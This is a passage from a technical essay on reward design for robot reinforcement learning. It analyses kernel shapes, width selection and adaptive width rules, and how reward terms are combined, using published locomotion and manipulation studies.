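With success defined as coming within 5 degrees of the goal, the linear part alone was enough for a fixed box but not for a varying one. Shirai and colleagues attribute the quadratic's failure to a lack of information early in training, and suggest that in the combined reward the quadratic term gives a stronger gradient close to the goal. But a quadratic's slope is largest far from the goal and zero at the goal.

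A simpler explanation is the sign of the quadratic term. As printed, the term has a positive weight, so on its own it gives 0.185 per step for leaving the box flat and nothing for standing it up. The success bonus of 10 is too small to offset this. With a discount of 0.9 and demonstrations that take at least 60 steps, the bonus is worth 10 × 0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.018 at the start of the episode, while leaving the box flat indefinitely is worth 1.85. The reward also contained terms for imitating demonstrations, but the progress term favours a policy that never moves the box. If the printed sign is correct, the ablation shows that rewarding error fails, and it is not evidence about quadratic penalties.

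The improvement from 70.1 to 88.2 degrees is harder to dismiss. With the printed sign, the combined reward steepens a little as the box rises, from a slope of 0.76 when the box is flat to 1 at the goal. It is unclear whether that caused the improvement, because the 50 episodes show the variation between tests of a policy, not between training runs.

### Heavier tails: the Cauchy kernel

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding Key Estimation in Learning Robust Humanoid Locomotion*, use the Gaussian and Cauchy kernels side by side to train Wukong-IV, a humanoid 1.4 metres tall. They keep the Gaussian for tracking commands, for its behaviour near zero error. For gait and smoothness they use a generalised Cauchy kernel,

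1 / (1 + (x/σ)^(2β))

because its heavy tail still gives a learnable gradient when x is large. That suits quantities such as jumps in joint torque, which an untrained humanoid is likely to produce in abundance. The kernel also has a convenient scale, since the reward is always half its maximum at x = σ.

The exponent β changes the shape considerably:

| Kernel | Value at σ/2 | Value at σ | Value at 2σ |
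|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.018 |
| Cauchy, β = 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Cauchy, β = 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.015 |

With β = 3, which Wang and colleagues use for foot impacts and energy use, the kernel is close to a tolerance band. Values below half of σ reduce the reward by less than 2 per cent, which makes sense for impacts because they don't need to be zero. But at 2σ this kernel is below the Gaussian, and its tail is heavier only further out, so β = 1 is a better choice for a designer who picks the Cauchy family for its tail.

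All six policies in the experiments use the same rewards and differ in which hidden quantities, such as body speed, the network estimates. The robot walked on stairs, slopes and grass, so the mixture of kernels works. But the experiments don't compare the Cauchy kernel with the Gaussian, so the argument for preferring the Cauchy kernel is mathematical.

### The flat top and the creeping robot

A heavier tail does nothing about the other flat region. Bora, whose humanoid crept forward when told to stand still, turns that failure into a proposition. Let v ≥ 0 be the drift speed under a zero command, and let g(v) collect every other effect of drifting on the return, such as easier balance. The total is

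f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v)

If g has a positive slope at zero, then v = 0 does not maximise f.

The kernel's derivative at zero is 0, so f′(0) = g′(0) > 0, and f increases as soon as the robot starts to drift. The size of the benefit and the kernel's weight and width affect only how far the robot drifts, not whether it drifts.

The only property of the Gaussian that the proof uses is its zero slope at the target, so the proof also applies to the quadratic, the Cauchy kernel and the logarithm with its ε. However, the logarithm is so steep near the target that the resulting drift would be negligible.

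Bora's remedy is an L1 penalty on speed, −λ|v|. The slope of the total just to the right of zero becomes g′(0) − λ. If λ is larger than g′(0), this slope is negative, and standing still earns more than any sufficiently slow drift. A faster drift could still earn more, because the guarantee is local. With λ = 1.5 and the penalty active only on zero commands, the measured drift was between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

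Under the proposition, the drift would be zero. One likely reason for the remaining drift is that a balancing robot sways, and averaging |v| over the sway smooths its corner at zero. Suppose the speed fluctuates by 0.05 m/s around its mean and drifting brings a benefit of 0.77 reward per m/s. The robot would then settle at a drift of about 0.1 m/s with the kernel alone, at a weight of 1, and about 0.025 m/s with the kernel and the L1 cost. The 0.05 m/s is a guess, so the agreement with the measured range is only suggestive.

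The unsquared exponential also has a corner at the target, with a slope of 1/σ, which would keep the policy from leaving the target for a small benefit, without an extra term. But the corner also penalises every small deviation from the commanded speed, including the normal speeding up and slowing down of a walking robot's body within each stride. Applying the L1 penalty only when the commanded speed is zero avoids this problem.

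The mathematics is sound, but the experiment comes from one author and used one simulated humanoid and one training seed, so it is unclear how much creeping to expect on other robots.

### Logarithmic rewards and dragged feet

Some tasks need precision more than tolerance. A robot crossing stepping stones has to put its feet on the stones, and a reward that is nearly full at an error of a few centimetres is of little use. For this, Jenelten and colleagues reward each foot with

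−ln(‖p* − p‖² + ε)

where p is the foot's position and p* the foothold that the planner chose. They call this a "hard" tracking task, because only a perfect placement earns the maximum, and describe their exponential reward for the body's motion as "soft".

While the error is well above √ε, the slope is about 2/x and grows as the foot gets closer. Each halving of the error therefore adds the same reward, ln 4 ≈ 1.39, whether the foot improves from 20 cm to 10 or from 2 cm to 1. Below √ε the slope falls back to zero. Exploration noise may stop the learner from using the full slope, because if the feet scatter by 2 cm between attempts, the learner responds to the reward averaged over that range.

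On real robots walking on flat ground at 0.4 to 1 m/s, the feet landed an average of 2.3 cm from their targets. Training took two weeks with 4,096 simulated robots, and Jenelten and colleagues conclude that accurate foot placement is inherently hard to learn. The 2.3 cm error does not isolate the effect of the logarithm, because the system also gives the policy the joint angles it should reach at touchdown.

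The steepness near the target also gives the robot a reason to drag its feet. If it receives the foothold reward on every control step, it can put a foot down in roughly the right place and earn more by sliding it towards the target. Each foot stays down for about 23 control steps per stride, and a foot that lands 4 cm off and slides to 2 cm would earn roughly 1.39 more on each remaining step. Any dense reward for foot position encourages some dragging, but the logarithm gets steeper as the foot approaches the target, whereas a Gaussian levels off.

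Jenelten and colleagues solve this by limiting when the policy can earn the reward, without changing the term's shape. The policy can earn it at most once per foot in each gait cycle, when the plan has that leg on the ground and the simulator registers contact. The foot normally meets both conditions at touchdown, so sliding it afterwards earns no further reward. A separate penalty on the power exerted at the feet also discourages scuffing.

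### The learning algorithm reshapes the reward again

How well a shape works also depends on how the algorithm uses differences in value. PPO changes an action's probability in proportion to its advantage. Other methods favour the best actions more strongly, which has a similar effect to making the reward steeper.

*GeMPO* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined the choice of shape with diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The method samples 64 actions in a state, estimates the value of each, and trains the policy to reproduce the better ones. An action's weight in training grows with how far its value exceeds a threshold. The weight is proportional to this excess in the linear scheme and to the square of the excess in the square scheme.

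They ran both schemes on two simulated running robots, a cheetah and a two-legged walker, using four rewards that increase with speed, listed here from flattest to steepest: a square root, a linear function, a square and an exponential. The exponential reward for the cheetah was, up to rescaling, exp(−|v − 10|) with v in m/s, which is the unsquared kernel with a width of 1 m/s. The cheetah cannot physically reach 10 m/s, so it spent all its training in the tail, where each additional 1 m/s multiplies the reward by 2.7.

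Over five seeds, the square scheme did better with the two flattest rewards, and the linear scheme did better with the exponential. The same pattern appeared in a one-dimensional test problem, where linear weighting did better with sharp reward peaks and square weighting did better with broad ones. Ma and colleagues present this as a qualitative guide. A natural reading is that a steep reward combined with a steep weighting makes the policy depend on very few samples, while a flat reward with a flat weighting barely separates good actions from mediocre ones.

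The runs show that a kernel that worked with one algorithm may need a different shape with another. They compare weighting schemes under each of the four rewards, so they do not show which reward makes a robot run fastest.

### Mixed forms

Slopes add, so a designer can combine shapes that are steep in different places. For example, a quadratic penalty with a small weight c gives the Gaussian a usable slope at large errors:

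exp(−x²/σ²) − c·x²

With σ = 0.5 and an illustrative c = 0.1, the slope at an error of 0.1 m/s is 0.79, almost the same as before. At 2 m/s, the slope rises from about two millionths to 0.4. At that error, the single-decision robot would now need about eight samples instead of 36 billion.

Adding a quadratic penalty to the exponential kernel removes the term's lower bound. If falling ends the episode, large penalties can then give the agent a higher return for falling early. The quadratic also has zero slope at the target, so the combined term is as prone to creeping as the kernel alone.

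A small linear penalty would help both at 2 m/s and at the target. Replacing c·x² with 0.4x keeps the slope at 0.4 at 2 m/s and raises it to 0.4 at the target, which is enough to stop slow drift if drifting gains less than 0.4 reward per m/s. This makes the linear penalty the better choice for standing still. When imitating human motion, a deviation of a centimetre or two usually does no harm, so the quadratic has the advantage of barely penalizing small errors.

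## Choosing the width: smooth guidance against fidelity to the goal

Whichever shape a designer picks, it still needs a width, and the width affects two things at once. It sets how far from the target the learner still gets useful guidance, and how closely the trained robot ends up following the command. Take the Gaussian kernel again, and a humanoid that gains 0.77 reward per m/s from drifting when it should stand still:

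| Width σ (m/s) | Speed at which it settles | Slope at an error of 1 m/s | Slope at an error of 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 m/s | 0.0000036 | 10⁻²⁶ |
| 0.5 | 0.10 m/s | 0.15 | 0.0000018 |
| 1 | 0.49 m/s | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The kernel is nearly flat at the target, so the final error grows roughly with the square of the width σ. Doubling σ doubles the distance over which the term gives guidance, but makes the final error at least four times larger.

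Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DexGO*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They trained a simulated hand to carry an object to a new place while changing its grip. The reward was exp(−E²/2σ²), where E combines the errors of the wrist, the object and the fingers into one distance. Some goals kept the type of grip, and others required a switch between a fingertip pinch and a full grasp, which starts much further from the goal. The strict test allowed errors of 5 mm and 5 degrees, and the relaxed test allowed twice that. Success rates in per cent were:

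| Width | Same grip, strict | Same grip, relaxed | New grip, strict | New grip, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 | 83.3 | 93.3 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| σ = 6 | 68.4 | 89.5 | 34.8 | 50.4 |
| σ = 10 | 52.9 | 81.8 | 13.3 | 21.0 |
| Narrowed from 10 during training | 92.1 | 94.7 | 67.8 | 70.6 |

On the easier goals, the widest kernel lost 29 points under the strict test, while the narrowest lost only 10. With σ = 10, the hand usually got close, but getting closer added little reward because a distance of 1 already gave 99.5 per cent of the maximum. On the harder goals, the narrow kernel almost never worked. At a distance of 10, it gives a reward of 0.000004, compared with 0.61 for the wide one.

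The numbers for new grips somewhat overstate the effect, because training unlocks combined tasks only after the hand has learned the simpler ones. A width that fails on a simple grip change therefore also keeps the hand from practising the combined tasks.

### The slope is greatest when σ equals the error

Suppose the learner's error is currently x, and the designer wants the strongest possible guidance at that error. For the unsquared kernel exp(−x/σ), the size of the slope is

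(1/σ) · exp(−x/σ)

A smaller σ raises the first factor and lowers the second. Differentiating with respect to σ gives

(x − σ)/σ³ · exp(−x/σ)

This is positive while σ is below x and negative once σ is above it, so the slope is greatest at σ = x, where it equals 1/(2.718x), or about 0.37/x. The Gaussian form exp(−e²/σ²) has its greatest slope at σ = e, by the same calculation. (This doesn't contradict the earlier result that a Gaussian is steepest at 0.71σ. There the width was fixed and the error varied.)

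Missing the best width costs much more on one side than on the other:

| Width as a multiple of the error | Share of the best slope, unsquared | Share of the best slope, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9% | less than a millionth of 1% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 82% | 53% |
| 5 | 45% | 10% |

A designer who has to guess should therefore guess wide, particularly with a Gaussian.

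Vona and Lauga (2021), in *Stabilising viscous extensional flows using Reinforcement Learning*, happened to test the rule. They simulated four rotating cylinders in a fluid and trained a controller to hold a drop at the centre, although the flow tends to carry it away. The reward was exp(−p(1 − cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the drop's movement and the direction to the centre. This is the unsquared kernel with error 1 − cos θ and width 1/p. They tried peakedness values p from 0.01 to 10. Results were nearly the same for p from 0.5 to 1.5, which corresponds to widths from 0.67 to 2, and worse at the extremes. A drop that moves in a random direction has an average error of 1, so the rule predicts a best width of 1 at the start of training, which is within the range that worked well.

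Vona and Lauga attribute the failures at both extremes of p to how poorly the reward distinguishes between actions. With p = 0.01, moving straight away from the centre still earns 98 per cent of the maximum, so the reward barely separates good actions from bad. With p = 10, moving sideways earns 0.00005 and moving backwards 0.000000002, and the learner treats both as equally bad. Part of the problem at p = 0.01 may be fixable, because their algorithm doesn't rescale advantages, so a reward with a tiny range also produces tiny updates. They also found that the step size affected learning speed more than any other setting.

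### KungfuBot: a width that follows the error

The rule has an obvious difficulty, since the error changes during training and nobody knows the final error in advance. Xie and colleagues, whose humanoid imitates martial-arts moves, treat the choice as two nested optimisation problems. They replace the policy with a list of errors x₁ to x_N, one for each step of the motion. The inner problem stands for training with a given σ:

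choose x to maximise Σ exp(−xᵢ/σ) + R(x)

Here R(x) stands for everything else that influences the errors, such as the robot's physics and the other reward terms. The outer problem is to find the σ that minimises the sum of the errors from the inner problem. Its objective is not the reward, because a designer could always raise the reward by widening the kernel.

To solve it, they assume that R is linear. They then work out how the inner solution x* moves when σ changes, and set the total movement to zero. For each step the movement is proportional to (σ − xᵢ*)/σ, so the sum is zero when

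σ = (x₁* + … + x_N*)/N

The best width is the mean error of the fully trained policy. That can't be computed beforehand, because the trained policy depends on σ. So they start with a wide kernel, keep a running average x̂ of the tracking error, and update

σ ← min(σ, x̂)

As the robot improves, x̂ falls and the kernel narrows, which sharpens the guidance at the smaller error. The minimum prevents σ from growing again.

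In one motion, a punch from a low stance, the width for the head and hands started at 0.015 and fell to 9.94 × 10⁻⁴ after 5,000 training steps, 5.56 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000, 3.70 × 10⁻⁴ after 50,000 and 3.18 × 10⁻⁴ after 150,000. The error x in this term is a squared distance, so the equivalent Gaussian widths are the square roots of these values, about 12 cm at the start, 3.2 cm after 5,000 steps and 1.8 cm after 150,000. Most of the narrowing therefore happened in the first 5,000 steps, while the robot was still learning the rough shape of the movement.

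### Does the derivation hold?

If R is linear, the equation for σ, as written, describes a point that training would avoid. The inner objective for one step is then exp(−x/σ) + ax plus a constant. Its second derivative, exp(−x/σ)/σ², is positive everywhere, so the function is convex and the point where its slope is zero is a minimum. With σ = 1 and a = 0.5, the slope is zero at x = 0.69, where the objective is 0.85, compared with 1 at x = 0 and 1.14 at x = 2. A learner that maximises this objective would move away from 0.69 in either direction.

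The outer step has the same problem. Along these stationary points, σ = x* gives the largest error, not the smallest.

The result makes sense if the point where the slope is zero is read as a threshold. When the error is below it, the tracking term outweighs the gain from sloppiness and the error shrinks to zero. When the error is above it, the error grows. Setting σ equal to the threshold makes the threshold as large as possible. In the example, this maximum is 0.74, reached only when σ = 0.74, so no width can bring back a robot whose error is larger. Under the linear assumption, the rule therefore picks the width that lets training recover from the largest error. This is a reasonable aim, but not the one Xie and colleagues had in mind when they set out to derive the rule.

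The rule still holds as intended if there is only one step and the inner objective has a true maximum at some error x* above zero. This requires R to curve downward strongly enough to outweigh the kernel's upward curve. At such a maximum, whatever the form of R, widening the kernel reduces the error while σ < x* and increases it once σ > x*, so the error is smallest at σ = x*.

For example, let R(x) = −2(x − 1)², so that the other terms favour an error of 1. The trained error is 0.99 with σ = 0.2, 0.90 with σ = 0.90 and 0.96 with σ = 5. In this example, if the policy converges fully between updates, the update rule lowers σ towards the best value without passing it.

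With many steps, setting the width σ to the mean error is only a heuristic. If the steps don't affect each other, the exact condition is that σ equals a weighted mean of the errors, in which a step counts for more when its tracking reward is sensitive to σ and its error is easy to change. For two steps with errors of 0.5 and 1.5 that are equally hard to change, the best width is about 0.69, but using the mean of 1 loses only 4 per cent of the total slope. If the errors are 0.2 and 1.8, the best width is 0.2 and using the mean loses almost half.

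The mean may still be the better choice in that second case. The width that minimises total error leaves almost no slope on the hard step (0.0006, against 0.17 with σ = 1), and in a martial-arts move the hard step might be the kick. Even the weighted mean is an approximation, because on a real robot the steps affect each other. A bad landing, for example, disrupts everything after it.

### The adaptive width against fixed ones

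Since the theory is loose, the experiments matter more. Xie and colleagues compared the adaptive rule with four fixed settings of the nine tracking widths. "Coarse" is identical to the adaptive rule's starting widths. "Medium" is about three times narrower. "Upper bound" and "lower bound" are roughly the largest and smallest widths at which the adaptive rule settled across motions. The average position errors of the body parts, in millimetres over three training runs, were:

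| Motion | Adaptive | Coarse | Medium | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabs | 44 | 64 | 51 | 46 | 49 |
| Charleston dance | 95 | 119 | 84 | 87 | 359 |
| Roundhouse kick | 53 | 77 | 63 | 55 | 70 |
| Bruce Lee's pose | 196 | 239 | 470 | 251 | 158 |

The coarse setting uses the width at which the adaptive rule starts, so comparing the first two columns shows the effect of narrowing. Narrowing reduced the error on every motion, by 18 to 32 per cent. Compared with the better fixed settings, the adaptive rule had the lowest error on two motions but was beaten on two others. On one of those, the Charleston, the gap to the best setting was smaller than the 14 mm spread between the adaptive rule's runs.

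The adaptive rule protects against choosing a bad fixed width. The narrowest setting performed best on Bruce Lee's pose but failed badly on the Charleston, while the medium setting did the reverse. A designer would not know beforehand which to use, and two of the four fixed settings came from the adaptive runs.

The rule also depends on its starting values. For the jabs, the width for body rotation started at 0.1 and ended at 0.0998, so the running error evidently barely fell below 0.1. Because σ can only shrink, the rule could not have widened it if 0.1 had been too narrow.

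Xie and colleagues also report a much larger improvement over OmniH2O and ExBody2, two earlier humanoid tracking systems with fixed widths, but this comparison is poor evidence about σ. On easy motions, the new system's average error was 53 mm, against 234 mm for OmniH2O and 588 mm for ExBody2. Xie and colleagues credit the adaptive widths, but the systems also differ in other ways. Both older systems first train a teacher that sees the full simulator state and then a student that copies it, and they use different tracking rewards. The new system trains one policy directly, with a separate value estimate for each reward term and a reward for matching the foot contacts of the reference. Even with its coarse setting, which never narrows, its error was 64 mm on the jabs, one of the easy motions. Most of the gap to OmniH2O must therefore come from something other than the adaptive width.

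### One width for each motion

Xie and colleagues train a separate policy for every motion. Pan, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Agility Meets Stability*, train one policy on more than 8,000 recorded human motions and 10,000 synthetic balancing poses. A width that suits a slow one-legged stance would be too narrow for a run, so they keep a separate set of widths for each motion, with different values for different parts of the body. The update is a moving average:

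σ_new = (1 − α) · σ + α · current error

Unlike the rule with the minimum, this one lets σ grow again if tracking gets worse.

Replacing these adaptive widths with fixed ones raised the average position error over all motions from 54 to 80 mm. Removing the component that makes the policy practise difficult motions more often raised the error only to 58 mm. The first result is better evidence for adaptive widths than the comparison with OmniH2O, because the rest of the system stayed the same. The size of the gain still depends on how good the fixed widths were.

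If σ can grow, the reward can stop reflecting how well the robot tracks. When σ always equals the error x, the reward is exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 whether tracking is good or bad, and the slope is 0.37/x. A motion with ten times the error then gets a tenth of the slope, so the policy can fail to improve on it while σ for that motion grows to match. PPO doesn't account for future changes in σ, so it would not learn to track badly in order to widen σ. But the designer has to use the raw error, not the reward curve, to judge whether tracking is improving.

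Many recent systems use fixed widths. *MimicAll* (2026), which trains one policy for several different humanoids, sets the scales to 0.3 for position, 0.4 for orientation and 1.0 for linear velocity. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses the same three values. When the reference motion itself is out of balance, it lowers the weight of the tracking terms but keeps their width. This gives the robot more freedom to stay upright but no extra guidance when it is far from the reference. *HuMBLE* instead adjusts the scaling of the errors and the kernel's sensitivity to suit the motion that the robot is tracking.

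### Strict rewards learn slowly and end up better

The same trade-off occurs without exponential terms. In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) found it in a model simple enough to solve with equations. A learner makes 13 left-or-right decisions in an episode and receives a reward at the end if at least n were correct. Lowering n speeds up early learning but reduces final accuracy.

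A lenient criterion gives feedback almost at once. A learner that guesses at random gets all 13 decisions right in one of every 8,192 episodes on average, at least 10 right in about 5 per cent of episodes, and at least 7 right in half of them. But a lenient criterion also rewards episodes that contain mistakes, which reinforces those mistakes along with the correct decisions.

Patel and colleagues then tested this on *Bossfight*, a video game in which the player dodges projectiles. Over ten runs per condition, agents that trained with one life learned more slowly than agents that trained with four, but eventually survived better when both had one life. In *Pong*, where the agent earned a reward only if it kept the ball in play for a set time, longer times slowed learning, as expected. Training stopped before performance levelled off, so the *Pong* results do not show which agents would have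 ended up best.

These rewards have a hard threshold, whereas an exponential always gives slightly more reward for a smaller error. On a robot, the two have similar results in practice because competing rewards and exploration noise easily outweigh such slight differences.

The same model suggests a way around the trade-off. For a learner rewarded only for a perfect episode, Patel and colleagues derived the episode length that gives the fastest improvement at each moment of training. This length starts short and grows as the learner improves, so the learner should face an easy criterion first and a strict one later.

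### Schedules and curricula

The simplest way to apply this to a kernel is a fixed schedule. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Tracking Easy*, tighten the widths of their humanoid's tracking rewards from a starting value to a final value over the training iterations. They do this because a policy trained on many motions gets fewer samples of each one, and the tighter reward is meant to push the tracking errors down further. A schedule needs no error estimate and doesn't react to a temporary dip in the error, but it also keeps tightening the reward even if the robot is learning slowly.

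Li and colleagues make the schedule depend on success. Each of their 15 tasks starts with a width of σ = 10, which drops to the next value when the hand comes within σ of the goal in more than 40 per cent of attempts. Once a task's width falls below 2, the system counts the task as learned and unlocks the combinations that build on it.

A designer can also keep the width fixed and keep the error small by starting with easier targets. Suppose a walking robot has σ = 0.5 m/s and cannot yet move. The slope of its reward is 0.0000018 under a command of 2 m/s, but 1.47 under a command of 0.5 m/s, which is the best that any Gaussian width could give at that error. Once the robot can walk at 0.5 m/s, the designer raises the command to 1 m/s. At its old speed, the robot's error is then 0.5 m/s again, so the slope is still 1.47. Four such stages reach 2 m/s without the robot ever being far out in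 the tail. This method, called a command curriculum, works only if each speed is a useful start for the next. For example, a shuffle that earns full reward at 0.5 m/s may be a poor basis for running.

Li and colleagues unlock tasks on the same principle. When they instead trained the hand on all combinations from the start, with separate widths for each task, strict success on new grips fell from 67.8 to 61.0 per cent.

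Xie and colleagues also apply a curriculum to the termination condition. An episode ends when the robot strays too far from the reference, and the permitted deviation shrinks from 1.5 to 0.3 during training. Early on, the robot can therefore make large errors and still collect experience of the rest of the motion.

### When the width shrinks too soon

If the width of a Gaussian kernel drops from 1 to 0.3 m/s while the robot's error is still 1 m/s, the slope falls from 0.74 to 0.0003, a factor of more than 2,000. The term no longer guides the robot, even though the robot performs no worse than before, and what it learns next depends on the other reward terms. With the unsquared kernel, the same change would reduce the slope by only a factor of three.

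This mistake is likely when σ is set from an average error. If a robot tracks 95 per cent of a motion with an error of 0.1 and the remaining 5 per cent with an error of 2, its mean error is 0.195. Setting σ to that mean in the unsquared kernel gives a slope of 3.1 on the easy part and 0.0002 on the hard part. As the robot improves on the easy part, the mean error falls and the kernel narrows, which leaves even less guidance on the hard part, where the robot needs it.

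The same thing can happen between tasks. Li and colleagues trained two versions on all goals from the start, one with a single shrinking width and one with separate widths. Success on same-grip goals was similar (88.6 per cent with the single width and 89.9 per cent with separate widths), but success on new grips was only 38.6 per cent with the single width, compared with 61.0 per cent with separate widths. They conclude that successes on easy goals narrowed the shared kernel before the hand had learned the hard ones. The single-width version also had no task groups, so it presumably lost the extra practice that the full system gives to weak tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

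Early measurements of the error can be misleading too. Xie and colleagues start episodes at random points of the motion with the robot already in the reference pose, and end them when it strays too far. A robot that soon falls over contributes mostly steps from just after the start, when its error is still small. The running average could then be lower than the error over a whole motion, and a width that never grows could not be corrected afterwards.

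Keeping a wide kernel alongside the narrow one reduces all of these risks. With half the weight on σ = 1 and half on σ = 0.3, the slope at an error of 1 m/s is 0.37, compared with 0.0003 for the narrow kernel alone. But the slope near the target is smaller, dropping from 2.0 to 1.1 at an error of 0.1 m/s.

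## Combining terms and handling the end of an episode

Most terms in a walking reward encourage different behaviours, unlike two kernels on the same error, which both encourage reducing it. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained ANYmal robots on a weighted sum of nine terms. Some reward following the commanded velocity and taking longer steps, while others penalise joint torque, abrupt movement and collisions. How a designer combines such terms determines which ones the robot can neglect without losing much reward. It also determines whether the robot gains by falling over, because a fall ends the episode and cancels every later reward and penalty.

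### Sums: a gain in one term can pay for a loss in another

With σ = 0.5 m/s and a weight of 1 for the velocity kernel, increasing the speed error from 0.1 to 0.2 m/s reduces the reward by 0.11 per step. A less accurate gait therefore earns more in total if it lowers torque penalties by more than 0.11 per step. Under a 1 m/s command, walking at exactly the commanded speed earns 0.98 more per step than standing still, but under a 0.3 m/s command it earns only 0.30 more. If the penalties for walking exceed that margin, standing still is the better policy.

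Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* that low penalties on torque and joint speed led to unnatural motion, while high ones led to a robot that just stood still. To avoid both, they multiplied every cost except the main objective by a factor that starts at 0.3. After each training iteration they raised the factor to the power 0.997, which moves it slowly towards 1 (it passes 0.9 after about 810 iterations). The robot therefore learns to walk while the penalties are still small, which helps if standing still is only a local optimum. If the final weights make standing still the best policy overall, the schedule only postpones the problem.

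Tsuruhara, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026), in *SHOES*, saw the same collapse while adapting a robot that could already walk. They fitted shoes to a Unitree Go2, and in simulation the shoes cut its speed in the commanded direction to 67 per cent of the barefoot level. They froze the original policy and trained a small set of corrections on top of it. When they kept the shaping terms from the original fifteen-term reward, the policy collapsed into standing still or walking conservatively.

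They report this in one sentence, without measurements, but their formulas make it easy to believe. Suppose the command is 0.3 m/s straight ahead and the robot stands in its default pose. It earns 0.70 for forward speed, 1 for turning rate, 1 for posture and about 0.28 for having its feet on the ground when the gait schedule requires it. The total is 2.98 out of a possible 3.5, and a motionless robot avoids the penalties for foot slip and joint acceleration.

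For the adaptation, Tsuruhara and colleagues kept only the two velocity terms, with weights of 10 and 2, and set the width for linear velocity to 0.3 times the commanded speed, with a minimum of 0.05 m/s. Standing still under the same command then earns about 0.00015 out of 10 for speed. After 30,000 steps the robot was back to 93.5 per cent of its barefoot speed, averaged over six runs. On four other kinds of footwear the fall rate dropped from 55.4 to 6.3 per cent, even though the new reward had no penalty for falling. The measure of jerky action rose by 9 per cent on the same footwear.

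Dropping the shaping terms was only one of three changes; the weights and the width also changed. The frozen policy also matters, because it preserves the gait originally learned with the shaping terms. When Tsuruhara and colleagues removed the limit on how far the corrections could depart from that policy, a single test run ended up merely avoiding falls, at around 67 per cent.

### A joint that no term covers

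Leaving out a term can also cause problems. Bora dropped the penalty on waist rotation when training the humanoid on rough terrain, because the reward configuration came from a robot that turns with its hips. The humanoid then kept its waist at the 45-degree limit on every step. Every logged statistic looked better than for the policy Bora trained after correcting the problem, including the reward (27.4 against 25.7) and the share of cases in which the robot fell (2.8 per cent against 5.3). The two rewards come from different reward functions, so their difference means little, but the lower fall rate suggests that the twisted posture made balancing easier.

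Bora explains that some other part of the return nearly always depends slightly on the joint. If that part keeps rising as the waist turns, even slowly, the return is highest at the joint's limit. Adding a penalty −μ(q − q₀)² on the waist angle q moves the optimum close to the desired angle q₀. With a benefit of 0.1 reward per radian and μ = 1, the waist would settle only 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) from q₀. Logging each reward term separately would not have revealed the twist, since no term measured it.

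In the final version, the waist has a commanded angle q*, which is set to zero half the time and otherwise drawn from within 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) of centre. The reward is exp(−(q − q*)²/0.2²). If the waist is stuck at its limit and the target is zero, the reward is 0.0000002 and its slope is too small to learn from. But some of the random targets are near 40 degrees, only 5 degrees from the limit, and the policy could start learning from those.

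### Products: every factor has to be good

Multiplying the terms instead of adding them increases the penalty for neglecting any one of them, because one factor near zero brings the whole reward near zero. *RL + Model-based Control* (2023) multiplies kernels for a legged robot's body height, velocity, turning rate and foot position, then multiplies the result by a regulariser of similar exponential form.

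The cost is a weaker slope. For r = k₁ · k₂ · … · kₙ, the slope with respect to the first error is

∂r/∂e₁ = (∂k₁/∂e₁) · k₂ · … · kₙ

so the values of all the other kernels scale it. With ten kernels at 0.5 each, the reward is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 and each slope shrinks to 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002 of its normal size. In a sum, the same ten kernels would give 5 and keep their full slopes.

If the kernels are Gaussian, the product is itself a single Gaussian:

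exp(−(e₁²/σ₁² + … + eₙ²/σₙ²))

Multiplying Gaussian kernels gives the same relative slopes as summing quadratic penalties, so the policy is pushed hardest to reduce the largest error, measured in kernel widths. A sum of Gaussians provides little gradient for an error far out in the tail. But every added factor pushes the robot further into the tail of the combined kernel. Widening all ten kernels by a factor of √10 ≈ 3.2 would bring the product back to 0.5 but flatten its top. Starting near the target also helps. *RL + Model-based Control* starts each episode from a pose in a randomly chosen reference motion.

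### Penalties inside an exponential

Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, use a mixture of sum and product for a four-legged robot with many gaits. They add up the positive velocity-tracking terms to get r_task and the negative penalties to get r_aux, and combine them as

r = r_task · exp(0.02 · r_aux)

The concern was that the robot might abandon the task or end the episode early if penalties outweighed the tracking reward. Here the total reward is always positive, and for a given level of penalties it grows in proportion to r_task.

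Penalties can still make standing in place the better choice. Perfect walking earns exp(−p), where p is the size of the penalty exponent. If standing incurs no penalties and σ = 0.5, standing under a 1 m/s command earns exp(−4), so walking earns more as long as p is below 4. Under a 0.5 m/s command, p must be below 1.

The form also affects the order in which the robot learns skills. The slope of the reward with respect to a penalty is proportional to r_task, so a robot that can't yet follow the command gains almost no reward by moving more smoothly. This incentive grows as tracking improves, much as it does under the schedule of Hwangbo and colleagues, except that it depends on performance instead of time. Similarly, a robot that thrashes about has a small exponential factor, which weakens the tracking slope.

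The constant 0.02 is worth checking before copying the formula, because it is probably a width, which belongs in the denominator. In the published table, the torque penalty is 0.00002 times the sum of squared torques, so twelve joints at 10 newton-metres each give r_aux = −0.024. Multiplying this by 0.02 and taking the exponential gives a factor of 0.9995, so the penalty would have almost no effect. Dividing by 0.02 instead gives a factor of 0.30.

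### Clipping the total at zero

The legged_gym code that Rudin and colleagues released has a blunter option that replaces any negative total reward with zero. By default, LeggedGym-Ex, a framework based on legged_gym, turns this option on and gives the termination penalty a weight of zero (*legged_robot_config.py*).

Clipping the total reward at zero ensures that staying upright never gives a negative reward, but it also makes the reward completely flat wherever the penalties exceed the kernel. With σ = 0.5 and penalties of 0.3 per step, every speed error above 0.55 m/s gives zero reward. The kernel alone would still have a slope of 1.3 at that point, so clipping removes a useful learning signal. Reducing the penalties doesn't increase the reward in the flat region either, unless it brings the total above zero. An untrained robot therefore has to leave the region by chance.

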